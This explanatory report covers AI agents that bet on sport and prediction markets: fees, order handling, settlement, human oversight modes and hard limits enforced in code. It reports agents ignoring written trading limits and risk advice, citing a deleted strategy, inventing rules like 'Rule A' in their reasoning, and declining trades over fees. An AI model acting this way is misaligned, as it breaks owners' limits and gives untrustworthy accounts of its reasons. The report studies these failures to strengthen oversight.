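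The formula still fits Kalshi's general prices in 2026. InGame (2026), which compared American prediction markets' fees as of late August, describes Kalshi's as highest for contracts priced mid-range and low near 0 and 100 cents. But Kalshi's *Fees* warns that some markets have different fees, often for special events such as large sporting championships, so an agent that bets on sport should look up the fee for each market.

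Other companies charge differently. InGame lists a flat fee of 2 cents per contract at Robinhood, which would leave 1 cent of profit in the example. On a long shot priced at 5 cents, that fee is 40% of the price, while the fee under Kalshi's formula is a third of a cent.

Small orders can cost more per contract because of rounding. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange keeps many customers' balances in whole cents and charges them the difference. One contract at 53 cents then costs 55 cents in total, which reduces the expected profit from 1.26 cents to 1 cent. Rounding hardly affects an order for 100 contracts. An owner who limits a new agent to tiny bets for safety can expect its results to look slightly worse than they would at a normal size.

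### Sending the order

An agent can guard against slippage by setting a maximum price, called a limit, on its order. Suppose it wants 100 contracts, and the market has 40 on offer at 53 cents and another 60 at 55. With a limit of 55 cents, it buys them all at an average of 54.2 cents. That is below the break-even price, but the total expected profit is only 6 cents, because the expected loss on the last 60 contracts cancels most of the expected gain on the first 40. With a limit of 54 cents, the agent buys only the first 40 and expects to make 50 cents.

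The agent must also tell the exchange what to do if only 40 of the 100 contracts are available. Kalshi offers three choices. A "fill or kill" order buys all 100 or none, so the agent would get nothing. An "immediate or cancel" order buys the 40 and cancels the rest. A "good till canceled" order buys the 40 and leaves an offer to buy 60 more at 54 cents, which anyone can accept later.

In the fee schedule that Arora and Malpani gave their agent, the fee for an order that waits for a counterparty is a quarter of the usual fee. If such an order at 53 cents fills and the estimate of 56% still holds, the expected profit is 2.6 cents instead of 1.3. But the other trader chooses when to accept the order. If a star player is injured while the agent is between two turns of its loop, people who have read the news can sell it contracts that are no longer worth 53 cents. Kalshi lets the sender set an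 expiry time on the order, which limits this risk.

Delays matter most during a game. FanDuel warns that "live" broadcasts can run late and that bets placed during play may take longer to process. Britain's Gambling Commission describes "courtsiding", in which a spectator at the event bets, or passes on information, before the odds reflect what has just happened. An agent that reads a score from a website and then takes half a minute to choose a bet is betting against people who get this information sooner.

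Bookmakers handle a changed price differently from exchanges. Under Fanatics Sportsbook's *Fanatics House Rules* (2025), a notice appears in the betslip if the odds get worse before the customer places the bet, but the company may accept better odds automatically. An agent that clicks through every message without reading it loses the protection this notice gives.

An agent that replaces an order may buy twice as much as it intended if the old order is still active when it sends the new one. Polymarket's *Order Management*, a guide for developers, tells them to wait until the company has confirmed the cancellation before sending the new order.

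A bet can't be changed once the other side has accepted it. Ameristar Black Hawk's *Sportsbook House Rules*, for example, don't allow customers of that American sportsbook to withdraw a bet after that point. On an exchange, the agent can sell its contracts to get out of a bet, but it may lose money. If it buys at 53 cents and the best offer from a buyer is 51, it loses 2 cents on the resale and pays the fee twice, for a total loss of about 5.5 cents per contract, more than four times the profit it expected.

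### Paper trades always fill

Owners often test an agent by paper trading, with pretend money at real prices. In Prediction Arena, four newer models traded on paper alongside the six live ones for the final three days. The paper orders always went through, but Zhang and colleagues report that the live models' orders often failed because nobody would trade at the requested price.

Paper results can mislead because the trades a live agent misses are not a random sample. Suppose an agent decides to buy at 53 cents, and good news lifts the price to 57 before the order arrives. A live order with a limit of 54 goes unfilled, while a paper account that always fills at the original price still buys at 53. If bad news instead lowers the price to 50, both accounts buy. The paper account therefore includes some winning bets that the live agent would miss, along with all the same losing ones. Zhang and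 colleagues cite the paper account's guaranteed execution as one reason not to compare the two groups of models directly.

PredictionMarketBench, by Arora and Malpani, falls between paper trading and live trading. It replays recorded order books from Kalshi, so an agent can buy only what people were offering at that moment. An order that waits joins the queue behind earlier orders, and every purchase carries a fee. The first version covers four markets from January 2026: the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York, college football, and an NFL game between Buffalo and Jacksonville. The recordings contain about 379,000 snapshots of the order books and 297,000 trades.

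Arora and Malpani tested three simple agents, each with $1,000 per market and a chance to act every five minutes. One traded at random and lost $5.13 in total. The second used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and lost $110.62. The third followed an old trading rule called Bollinger Bands, buying when a price dropped unusually far below its recent average and selling when it rose unusually far above. It made $66.68, but $64.10 of that came from the Bitcoin market.

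The language model lost slightly less per contract than the random agent, 5.3 cents against 6.2, but it lost far more overall because it traded 25 times as many contracts, even though it was instructed to be conservative and trade only with a clear edge. Fees explain at most a third of its loss, since they would have come to no more than about $36 on 2,077 contracts at the rates in its instructions. Arora and Malpani attribute the large losses mainly to contracts that settled against it. In the NFL game, only 66% of what it ordered was available, so the replay also reproduces some of the difficulty the live agents had.

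These results are weak evidence of what a current model would do. GPT-4.1 nano was a weak model even when it was new, and four markets are too few to rank trading strategies. The simulator also leaves out delays and other traders' reactions. When an agent buys 500 contracts in a real market, the price may move and other people may withdraw their offers, but the simulator replays the same recording whatever the agent does. The benchmark is more useful for testing whether an agent can handle fees, queues and partly filled orders before it is given real money.

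### Confirming what the agent bought

An exchange can accept an order without selling the agent anything. The example reply in Kalshi's documentation shows an order for ten contracts, all still waiting to be bought. An agent that takes "order created successfully" to mean "bought" will be wrong about what its account holds from then on. The agent needs to record the number of contracts it bought, the average price and the average fee, which Kalshi includes in its reply when a purchase goes through.

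If the connection fails before a reply arrives, the order may or may not have reached the exchange, and sending it again could double the bet. Kalshi lets a program attach its own identifier to each order, so after a failure the program can search its orders for that identifier before trying again.

Checking the account straight after an order can also mislead an agent. Kalshi warns that some of its records take a moment to show recent activity. An agent that doesn't see its new contracts and orders again may end up with twice the position it intended. The developer can avoid this by combining the exchange's direct replies with its live feed of updates, as Kalshi recommends. If the agent has bought too much, it can only sell the surplus at the going price.

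### Settlement and reconciliation

After the event, the exchange decides the outcome and pays the winners. Kalshi says this takes from one hour to more than twelve hours after a market closes, depending mainly on when the official source's data arrive. Combination bets can take longer because they are reviewed separately, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*. Polymarket contracts take about two hours if nobody disputes the result and as long as four to six days if someone does, according to *How do markets resolve and settle*, a help page from the trading app Catalyst. An agent that treats winnings as available before they are paid may try to bet money it does not have.

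Neither the agent nor its owner can do much about a settlement they think is wrong. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes a committee at Kalshi that can make binding decisions, but no independent appeal. It also describes a rule that lets the exchange settle an undecidable market at its last traded price. If that rule applied to the contract in the example and the last price was 53 cents, the agent would get back the 53 cents it paid but lose the fee.

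The payout that an agent records when it places a bet can become wrong, because bookmakers can change the payout later, even after paying it. FanDuel may reverse a settlement that it made in error or before the official result, and take the money back from the customer's account. It may also reduce a winning bet's profit if a rival withdraws before the start. The deduction is 45% of the profit if the rival's odds were 2.00. A parlay with one cancelled leg continues at lower odds.

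The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's records with the exchange's and correcting any differences. The program in Prediction Arena reconciled balances, position values, and profits after every trading cycle. Ordinary code can do the comparison, and it should treat the exchange's figures as correct unless there is a reason to dispute them.

By default, Kalshi's list of positions shows only unsettled ones, and older positions eventually move to a separate archive. A program that checks only the default list could treat a settled position as missing or fail to record a loss. The owner can correct the records later, but that won't change any bets the agent has already sized using the wrong bankroll.

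The records are more useful if they include the price at the moment of each decision as well as the price paid, because the owner can then tell slippage from bad forecasting. If an agent repeatedly decides to buy at 53 cents but pays 55, it needs a stricter price limit or a faster program, and a better forecasting model would not fix the problem.

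## What the human supervisor can still do

Records show an owner the mistakes an agent has already made. To supervise the agent while it bets, the owner has to learn of a bet in time, understand it well enough to recognise a mistake, and be able to stop or reverse it. Doing one of these well does not make up for failing at another. If an owner sees 80% of the bad bets in time, recognises half of those as bad, and stops 90% of the ones recognised, they prevent 36% of the bad bets. Stopping every bet they recognise as bad would raise that to only 40%, while recognising every bad bet they see in time would raise it to 72%.

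Companies offer owners four main roles. In the first, the owner must confirm each bet before the agent places it. In the second, the owner approves a strategy once, and software then carries it out within fixed conditions. In the third, the agent bets freely while the owner watches and can stop it. In the fourth, the owner states some preferences and leaves everything else to the agent. Prediction Arena gave people even less control, since its rules barred them from overriding a trade.

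### Approving each bet

ClawHub's *Sports Betting* is a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that people can add to the AI assistant OpenClaw. It lets the assistant bet from a crypto wallet through Azuro, a blockchain betting system. Before every bet, the assistant must state the stake, selection, match and odds, and wait for an explicit yes. Permission to bet on one game does not cover another. If a bet fails, the assistant must report the failure and ask again, even if the error seems temporary.

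The user learns of each bet before the assistant places it and can prevent it by doing nothing. Understanding the bet is harder, because the question the assistant must ask first doesn't include its estimate of the chance of winning. The user therefore cannot tell from the question why odds of 2.10 might be good value. A better question would include that estimate, the main reason for it, and any unusual settlement rule.

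The confirmation also depends on the model following instructions. Under the skill, the assistant runs a script that checks the market, signs the bet and sends it, and the skill's summary of that script mentions no step for user confirmation. A model that failed to follow the rule could apparently run the script anyway. It would be safer if a program outside the model asked the user for confirmation and signed the bet only after receiving it.

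### Approving rules in advance

Customers supervise Public's agents for Kalshi contracts, launched in September 2026, by approving rules. The customer describes a strategy to a chatbot, which turns it into a visual plan. According to Grigera Naón, the approved plan runs as fixed code, and the agent cannot trade outside the chosen conditions. A plan can send an alert when the odds change or buy and sell automatically. Public aims the product at investors who follow events such as interest-rate decisions, regulatory approvals and companies' quarterly shipments. A sports bettor could use it the same way, with a rule such as "buy up to $20 of Yes on the home team if the price is below 45 cents an hour before the game".

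The language model finishes its main work before any money moves. Public's help page *Agents* says that an approved plan runs the same way every time but that the conversation used to build it is not deterministic. Two customers could type the same request and get different plans. A customer therefore has to check the plan itself, even after asking for the right thing.

A supervisor can study a single rule more easily than hundreds of bets, but its consequences can still be surprising. Suppose the rule is to buy a team's contract whenever the price drops by 10 cents within an hour. The supervisor may have approved it with bettors who overreact to a bad first quarter in mind. But the agent would also buy just after the quarterback breaks an ankle, when the lower price may be correct or still too high.

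Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the company does not alert customers before a transaction or wait for them to confirm it, and nobody can cancel or reverse a transaction once it has gone through. The agreement was written for shares and cryptocurrencies, but a completed trade on Kalshi is just as final. The customer has to review completed trades promptly and act immediately to limit any losses. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* says that customers can see a full transaction history and can edit, pause or shut down an agent at any time. This lets them correct a bad rule after it has led to a bad trade.

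### Watching with the power to stop

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there, which limits losses. The customer gets a notification of every trade, can follow a live feed of the agent's activity, and can disconnect the agent with one tap (Robinhood, 2026). The separate account does less to protect privacy. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, although it can trade in only one.

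An owner who is notified only after a trade can still try to stop the next one, but only if they see the notification. Robinhood's *Device approvals*, a help page on signing in, says the company cannot always guarantee delivery of push notifications.

Robinhood promises in its May announcement that customers will "maintain oversight over their agents 24/7", but warns in the risk disclosure that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both statements can be true only if "oversight" means that the controls are available at all hours, whether or not anyone is using them. Robinhood also says in the disclosure that it does not supervise or monitor these outside agents and that customers must do so themselves. A customer who reads only the promise might reasonably think the company monitors the agents overnight.

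The stop control has limits too. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an agent before its release, pausing or disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. These are not the customer terms, but the problem is general. If an agent offers to buy 60 contracts on an exchange and the owner then disconnects it, someone can still accept the offer. Disconnecting also leaves the agent's existing positions open, including any it planned to sell. An owner who stops an agent should check its open orders and positions separately.

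Robinhood has since moved towards approval of each trade. On 29 September it announced agents built into its own app. Approval is on by default for these agents, and customers can change the setting at any time (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that about 29 million customers would have access and could also limit how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for agents from outside companies in mid-November, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the companies it lists. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, advertises the new approvals and repeats the warning about monitoring and stopping.

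A Robinhood agent could not yet bet on sport in mid-November. The company had listed event contracts as "coming soon" in May, and The Information wrote in July that they could be added after options and crypto. Finder's November guide says agents can trade shares, options and crypto but not event contracts or futures. It says Webull, a rival broker that also lets customers connect outside agents, does support event contracts. Robinhood therefore provides evidence about how people supervise trading agents, but not yet about agents that bet on sport.

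### Setting preferences only

An owner who sets only preferences might ask for "cautious bets on tennis" and let the agent choose every match, price and stake. Users of DX Terminal Pro, a crypto trading system, had roughly this role. The owner can see the results later but can't easily tell which bets followed from the request. An agent might take "cautious" to mean small stakes, few bets, or large stakes on strong favourites, and the last can lose a lot of money. Changing the preference affects only future bets, and the agent has to interpret the new wording too.

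A customer can go from watching an agent to only giving it preferences without any change in the software. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent look for opportunities overnight. If approvals are switched off, a sleeping customer would have given the agent some preferences but would have no practical way to supervise its trades until morning.

### Can the owner sell the bet back?

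One objection to approving bets in advance is that the owner could instead undo the agent's mistakes afterward. A trader can sell a prediction-market position before the event, and some bookmakers buy bets back.

This works fairly well for a clerical mistake that the owner notices at once. Suppose an agent buys 500 Yes contracts at 53 cents by mistake instead of No contracts. Selling them immediately at 51 cents, as in the earlier example, loses about $27 including fees, or a tenth of the $265 stake.

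If the owner notices a few hours later, buyers may be offering 38 cents or 64 cents. By selling then, the owner would lose about $92 or make about $38. If those prices are equally likely, the average is still a loss of about $27. The delay adds risk but doesn't increase the expected loss, which supports the objection.

When an agent makes a bet because it missed some information, its owner can sell only at the current price, which has usually fallen by the time the mistake is obvious. For example, if the agent bought a team's contract without knowing that the goalkeeper was injured, the price will probably fall as the news spreads.

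The same applies to a bookmaker's buyback. A $100 bet at odds of 2.00 on an evenly matched tennis player pays $200 if the player wins. If the player loses the first set and the chance of winning falls to 25%, the bet is worth $50 on average, and a bookmaker that wants a margin will offer less. Accepting the offer protects the owner from losing the remaining value but doesn't recover the first $50. An owner who checks the phone after the match has ended can no longer sell the bet back.

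### How much attention an agent takes

An agent that makes 12 to 15 decisions an hour makes 288 to 360 a day. At two minutes per decision, a person would need 9.6 to 12 hours a day to review one agent. The agent also makes decisions through the night, so one person could not review them all as they happen.

But most decisions do not lead to a bet, so an owner who reviews only orders has much less work. The table applies the two-minute allowance to some of the agents described earlier and to the schedule in Robinhood's employee agreement, which allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute.

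| What the person reviews | Number per day | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision of an agent that acts 12–15 times an hour | 288–360 | 9.6–12 hours |
| Every run of a task scheduled each minute | 1,440 | 48 hours |
| Every call to one model in Prediction Arena | 32–96 | 1.1–3.2 hours |
| Only the trades of one model in Prediction Arena | about 9 | 17 minutes |
| Every forecast in the $200 Kalshi trial by Gu and colleagues | about 62 | 2.1 hours |
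| Only the completed orders in that trial | about 9 | 18 minutes |

Approving about nine orders a day is feasible, although about three would arrive while the owner slept if the agent spread its trades evenly over 24 hours. An owner who reviews only orders will also miss the agent's failures to act, such as not selling after bad news. Two minutes per order may be too short, because reading the contract's terms, looking for recent news and checking the price could easily take ten. That would raise the daily total from 18 minutes to an hour and a half.

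A count of an agent's actions can be misleading. Robinhood reported in September that customers had opened over 150,000 agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Most of these uses are probably requests for information, though Roberts describes them as transactions. Of the ten tools listed in an early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, only the ones for placing and canceling orders change anything in the account.

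### Waiting for approval during a tennis match

Time matters more when the bet is on a game in progress. For example, an agent might be following a tennis match in which a player has just come back from 40–0 down. The agent estimates that the player has a 50% chance of winning the match, but a bookmaker is still offering odds of 2.30, which imply a 43.5% chance. If the agent's estimate is right, an immediate bet has an expected profit of 15% of the stake.

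The agent asks its owner for permission, and the owner answers two minutes later. By then the player has either won the game, raising the chance of winning the match to 60%, or lost it, lowering the chance to 40%. The bookmaker has updated its odds to 1.58 or 2.38 respectively, about 5% below the fair odds in each case.

ClawHub's skill treats the odds quoted to the owner as the minimum it will accept. If the player won the game, the odds of 1.58 are too low and the bet fails. The agent then has to ask for approval again, and that request can go out of date too. If the player lost the game, the odds of 2.38 meet the minimum and the bet goes through. It was a good bet when the owner approved it, but it now has an expected loss of 5%.

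An agent that rechecked its estimate after the owner replied would avoid the bad bet, but it would still miss the good one. The owner could instead approve a rule before the match, such as a $20 limit and a minimum edge of 10%. The agent could then act at once, but the owner would have to trust its estimate of the edge.

Human approval still works for a bet on next Sunday's match, when a two-minute delay will rarely matter. The example also assumes that the agent is faster than the bookmaker, which is doubtful for a language model. An owner who wants to approve every bet can avoid betting during games.

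### What people do when asked to approve

Nobody seems to have published a good study of how people's approval of an AI agent's bets changes over time. The nearest evidence comes from programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise its coding agent Claude Code, which normally asks permission before it changes files or runs commands. New users let it proceed without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

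Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be sensible in programming, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a bettor who makes the same change gives up the chance to reject a bet before the money is committed. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who keeps using the product, since people who trust an agent are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

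Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, and it warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful person would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were reasonable.

To study over-reliance on AI, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% and the others 85%, although all the doctors had been trained in AI. They had 75 minutes in total, an average of about 12 minutes per case, which is six times the allowance in the table above. The study was small and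 medicine differs from betting, but it suggests that an owner with some expertise can still approve a plausible explanation of a bad bet.

Owners could test their own attention. The program that asks for approval could occasionally insert a deliberately bad bet, such as one on the wrong side, and cancel it whatever the owner answers. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to the X-ray scans that baggage screeners check. If an owner approves most of the fake bets, their review is delaying the real bets but catching few of the bad ones.

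### The case for a person in every bet

The best argument for requiring approval for each bet is that the agent does not bet when supervision fails, for example because the owner is asleep, has lost the phone or never received the notification. Under the other arrangements, the agent keeps betting until someone intervenes.

Missing a good bet usually costs little. In the earlier example of 100 contracts at 53 cents, the expected profit was $1.26. Buying the wrong side of the same market would cost about $5.50 to undo even if the owner noticed at once, so preventing one such mistake makes up for missing four good bets. An owner may also have information the agent lacks, for instance that a match has moved to another stadium or that odds of 15.0 on a strong favourite must be a misprint.

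The argument holds only if the owner reads the requests, and the evidence on approval habits makes that doubtful after the first few hundred. A person who checks bets one at a time can also miss a fault that shows only across many bets. Any one of Gemini's near-maximum stakes at the World Cup could look reasonable, but together they showed that Gemini was hardly adjusting its stakes.

### The case for approving rules in advance

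Owners are likely to give a decision more careful attention when they approve a betting rule in advance than when they approve each bet. Two hours spent on a rule that later produces 300 bets works out to 24 seconds per bet, but in those two hours the owner can test the rule on past prices, look for cases where it fails and ask someone else to check it, which nobody can do in the 24 seconds before a single bet. The owner also makes the decision before having money on the game. Code that follows a fixed rule won't place a bet in the hope of winning back losses, as a person who has just lost three bets might.

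Because the code applies the rule the same way every time, the owner can also learn from its results. If a rule loses money over several hundred bets, the owner can change it and compare the new results with the old ones. When the owner approves each bet individually, the results depend on both the agent's judgment and the owner's mood, which makes it harder to know what to fix.

Rules cover only the situations their author thought of. An owner can let a language model handle exceptions, for example by adding "unless the news gives a good reason not to", but then the owner has not approved what the agent will treat as a good reason. The more judgment a rule leaves to the model, the closer the owner comes to setting only preferences. A strict rule avoids this but gives up much of the flexibility that makes a language model worth using.

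Whether an owner should approve each bet or approve the agent's rules depends on which mistakes are more likely and how large the bets are. Approving each bet is better for catching an occasional bet on the wrong side or at a misprinted price, while approving the rules is better for catching a strategy that stakes too much or has no edge. An owner can also do both, by approving a rule for routine bets and having the agent ask for confirmation when a bet is unusually large or its apparent edge is suspiciously good.

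A rough calculation can help set the bet size above which the agent should ask for approval. Suppose the owner's time is worth $15 an hour, so a two-minute review costs 50 cents, and rejecting a mistaken bet saves 10% of the stake. For a $5 bet, the saving is also 50 cents, so the review is worthwhile only if every bet is a mistake. For a $500 bet, it is worthwhile if one bet in a hundred is a mistake. Shin's arrangement on Kalshi roughly followed this logic, requiring confirmation for trades above $5. It set no limit on confirmed trades, which relies heavily on the person because one careless approval could commit the whole account.

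## Limits enforced outside the model

An owner who wants to confirm every bet above $5 can write that in the prompt, the text the model receives at each call, but the model may not follow the instruction. A hard limit is code outside the model that holds any bet above $5 until the owner replies, whatever the model writes.

### How well models follow written limits

In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a set of trading rules and had them trade shares and crypto with simulated money for about 30 days. Some rules were preferences, and others were "hard" rules, such as a ban on any single order above 20% of the account. A program checked each decision. The percentage of decisions that satisfied the hard rules ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt described profit as the agent's "primary mission", which may have lowered these percentages.

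GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max had particular trouble with a cap on how much they could hold in one asset. They often took the cap into account but made mistakes when combining their existing holding, the new order and the change in price, a calculation that ordinary code does reliably.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared an instruction with a hard limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to keep offers to buy and offers to sell open at the same time in a simulated market. It accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions with no control, in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and in none when a software check rejected orders that would cause this. The reminder didn't help the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which rarely made the mistake anyway and completed about a fifth less trading with the reminder.

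The software check also had a drawback, because Sonnet completed about 15% less trading under it. But only 16 of the 89 orders it rejected would have traded against the agent's own orders. Another 63 broke a separate limit on how many different prices the agent could quote. An owner who adds several limits at once should record which one rejects each order. Otherwise, the owner may blame a useful limit for trading lost to a badly chosen one.

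*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought. Wang and colleagues report that agents in Prediction Arena frequently ignored advice about risk, while a 15% cap per market, enforced in code, held. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes an agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and still cited that strategy three weeks after its deletion.

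### What the main limits can and cannot prevent

The simplest hard limit is a separate account, like the one Robinhood requires for outside agents. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, a guide to wallets on the TON blockchain, advises owners to fund an agent's wallet only with what it may risk. A separate account caps the total loss only if the agent cannot borrow or add money. A bookmaker's account with a saved debit card might not cap it, because an agent with the login could deposit more.

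A maximum stake stops a single oversized bet, such as $500 instead of $50 or a huge Kelly stake on a misprinted price, but it doesn't limit the number of bets.

A list of permitted markets keeps the agent away from contracts whose rules the owner has not read. An owner might allow bets on the winners of Premier League matches but no parlays, though the agent can still back the wrong team. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), software must deny a request outside the permitted scope even if the broker and the account could carry it out.

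A price tolerance, such as the 54-cent limit in the earlier example, protects against slippage but not against a bad estimate. If the agent wrongly estimates a team's chance of winning at 70%, it may set its limit at 68 cents, and the exchange will fill the order.

An owner can also give the agent a key that can place trades but cannot withdraw funds. This prevents the agent from sending money to the wrong address, but not from losing it on bad bets. The restriction applies only to that key. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), an automated audit from 26 February 2026, examined an add-on that let other AI assistants operate accounts in the crypto trading system DX Terminal Pro. The system's own agents could not withdraw money, but the add-on required a private key and could withdraw ether from the user's account.

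An agent can be stopped by hand or automatically. On TON, an owner can stop an agent by removing its key. Wang and colleagues' Raven-Agent has an automatic stop that blocks new positions once the account has fallen by a set percentage from its highest value. An automatic stop works while the owner is asleep, but it acts only after the losses, and it can stop a good agent that has been unlucky. Even with perfectly accurate estimates, a full Kelly bettor has roughly a 50% chance of falling to half the starting bankroll at some point, compared with about 1% for a quarter Kelly bettor. An owner who sets a strict stop therefore needs to keep the stakes small as well.

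### Why a cap on each bet does not cap the total

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and may stake at most 5% of its remaining money on each bet. If it stakes the maximum and loses ten times in a row, it has $599 left (0.95¹⁰ of the original amount). If each bet has an even chance of winning, a run of ten losses happens about once in 2,000 bets, or every seven or eight months at nine bets a day.

The agent can also lose the money slowly. The last column of the table shows how much the coin-tossing bettor described earlier would have left, on average, after placing nine bets a day for a month. At odds of 1.90, this bettor loses an average of 5% of each stake.

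| Maximum stake, as a share of the remaining bankroll | Left after 10 straight losses | Left after 20 straight losses | Average left after 270 bets without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 76% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 51% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 26% |

Bets placed at the same time can lose more, because the stakes do not shrink after each loss. Ten $50 bets on Saturday afternoon's matches can lose $500. An agent can also accidentally get around a cap on single orders. As Nandi and colleagues point out, a check that rejects an order for 60 units may accept six orders for 10. Raven-Agent therefore caps each trade, all open positions together, and positions that depend on the same event. The third cap matters in sport because bets on a team to win, to lead at half-time and to score first will often lose together.

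A daily loss limit has a similar gap if it counts only settled bets. With a limit of $100, the agent in the example could place all ten Saturday bets, because its recorded loss would be zero until the first match ended. If the limit counted every open stake as lost, the agent would have to stop after two bets. The limit also resets each day, so an agent that loses $100 a day can empty the account in ten days. A limit on how far the account can fall from its highest value would stop the agent before then.

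### Limits that stop working

A hard limit protects the account only while the code that enforces it is running. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, analysed 2,627 trades, most of them simulated, by four crypto agents that their company, Hygentra AI, runs. Each trade had a stop-loss, an order to sell once the price had fallen by a stated amount, and 97.5% of the money lost was within those amounts. But from 13 to 25 August 2026, while the company was moving its systems, a configuration setting switched off the stop-losses. One agent, limited to five positions, held more than that for 28 days and reached seven. The records also include 165 trades in two cryptocurrencies that were not on the agents' declared list.

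*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that over 48 hours, 24 of 35 new positions went without their protective orders because those orders exceeded a quota and the program could not retry them. A safer program would submit the trade and its protective order as one request, so that neither could go through alone. Owners can also test the limits by occasionally sending an order that the software should reject.

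Some developers use a language model to turn an owner's written policy into limits that software can enforce. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that this brings unpredictability back into a layer that should behave the same way every time. The owner therefore has to check the limits before they take effect, as with Public's trading plans.

### DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro tested such limits with real money on a much larger scale. It ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026, and 3,505 people each funded one agent with ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) built the system and describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. The agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly for the joke or the hype, and paid 2.3% in fees on every trade. They all used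 the same language model, Qwen3-235B, and traded about $20 million in total.

Owners could configure their agents, pause them, withdraw unused ether and order an emergency sale of everything. They could not choose ordinary purchases and sales. A trade went through six steps:

1. The owner set five sliders from 1 to 5, for trading activity, appetite for risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. The owner could also write strategies in ordinary language, each with a priority and an expiry date. The system stored all of this on the blockchain.
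2. About every five minutes, a program read the latest settings and combined them with prices, the agent's holdings and its recent decisions to make a prompt.
3. The model replied with exactly one action, which was to buy, sell or do nothing.
4. Ordinary code checked the action. It rejected trades in unlisted coins, trades the account could not afford, and trades above the maximum size or outside the price tolerance.
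5. The program sent the trade to the owner's "vault", a contract on the blockchain that held the money. The agent's key could trade but could not withdraw funds or change the settings.
6. The blockchain settled the trade, and the system saved the settings, prompt, reply, checks and result together.

The trade size slider and the maximum trade size looked similar, but the slider only added guidance to the prompt, while the code enforced the maximum as a hard limit. An owner could set the maximum anywhere from 5% to 100% of the available ether, and the price tolerance from 0.1% to 50%. At the loosest settings, these hard limits would have prevented very little.

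Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of trades settled successfully, but this counts only orders that had already passed the checks. If the checks rejected 200 of a model's 1,000 orders and 799 of the remaining 800 settled, the success rate would still be 99.9%. The figure shows that the last two steps worked, but it is little help in judging how often the model wrote a usable order. It also counts trades that lost money as successes, and only about 16% of the vaults finished in profit.

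A separate internal test measured whether models could construct a correct crypto trade. Claude 4 scored 87% in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 scored 96% in March 2026. Adding checks and other software around the model raised the score to 99.9%.

### Five failures before the launch

The team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the launch. It ran groups of about 2,000 test agents, replayed 3,000 recorded situations with different prompts, and used another model to sort 4,900 of the agents' explanations by the reasons they contained. These explanations are an imperfect guide to why a model acted, but the team also measured changes in the agents' trading.

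In 57% of decisions to sell, the agents cited rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". The rate fell to 3% after the team removed wording that sounded like a legal code, added a statement that past decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented rules and thresholds. The fix seems to have worked less well with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that the live agents fabricated something in 13.3% of trades, a rate that fell to 6.1% over three weeks. They also did so in 41% to 54% of decisions to do nothing. These figures cover more kinds of decision than the 57%, so they are not directly comparable.

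The second failure was "fee paralysis", in which agents declined to trade because of the 2.3% fee. When the sentence about the fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, 3% of the agents' explanations mentioned it. In the next version, the team moved the sentence to the first paragraph without changing its wording or the model, and the figure rose to 74%. The team then put the fee next to the coins' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, and the share of decisions to do nothing that were mainly about fees fell from 32.5% to below 10%.

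It is less clear that this second change helped the owners. Buying and reselling a coin cost about 4.5% in fees, which an agent without an edge should refuse to pay. The team wanted agents to weigh the fee sensibly but had no measure of how much they should trade.

Agents also misunderstood how a coin paid out. The event periodically eliminated the coin with the lowest total value and compensated its holders with another coin. When a coin called DOGPANTS crashed during an elimination, agents placed 4,938 orders to sell it in three hours, although holding it could have paid more. The team rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before the crash. Afterward, the share of ether that agents in the affected test group had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

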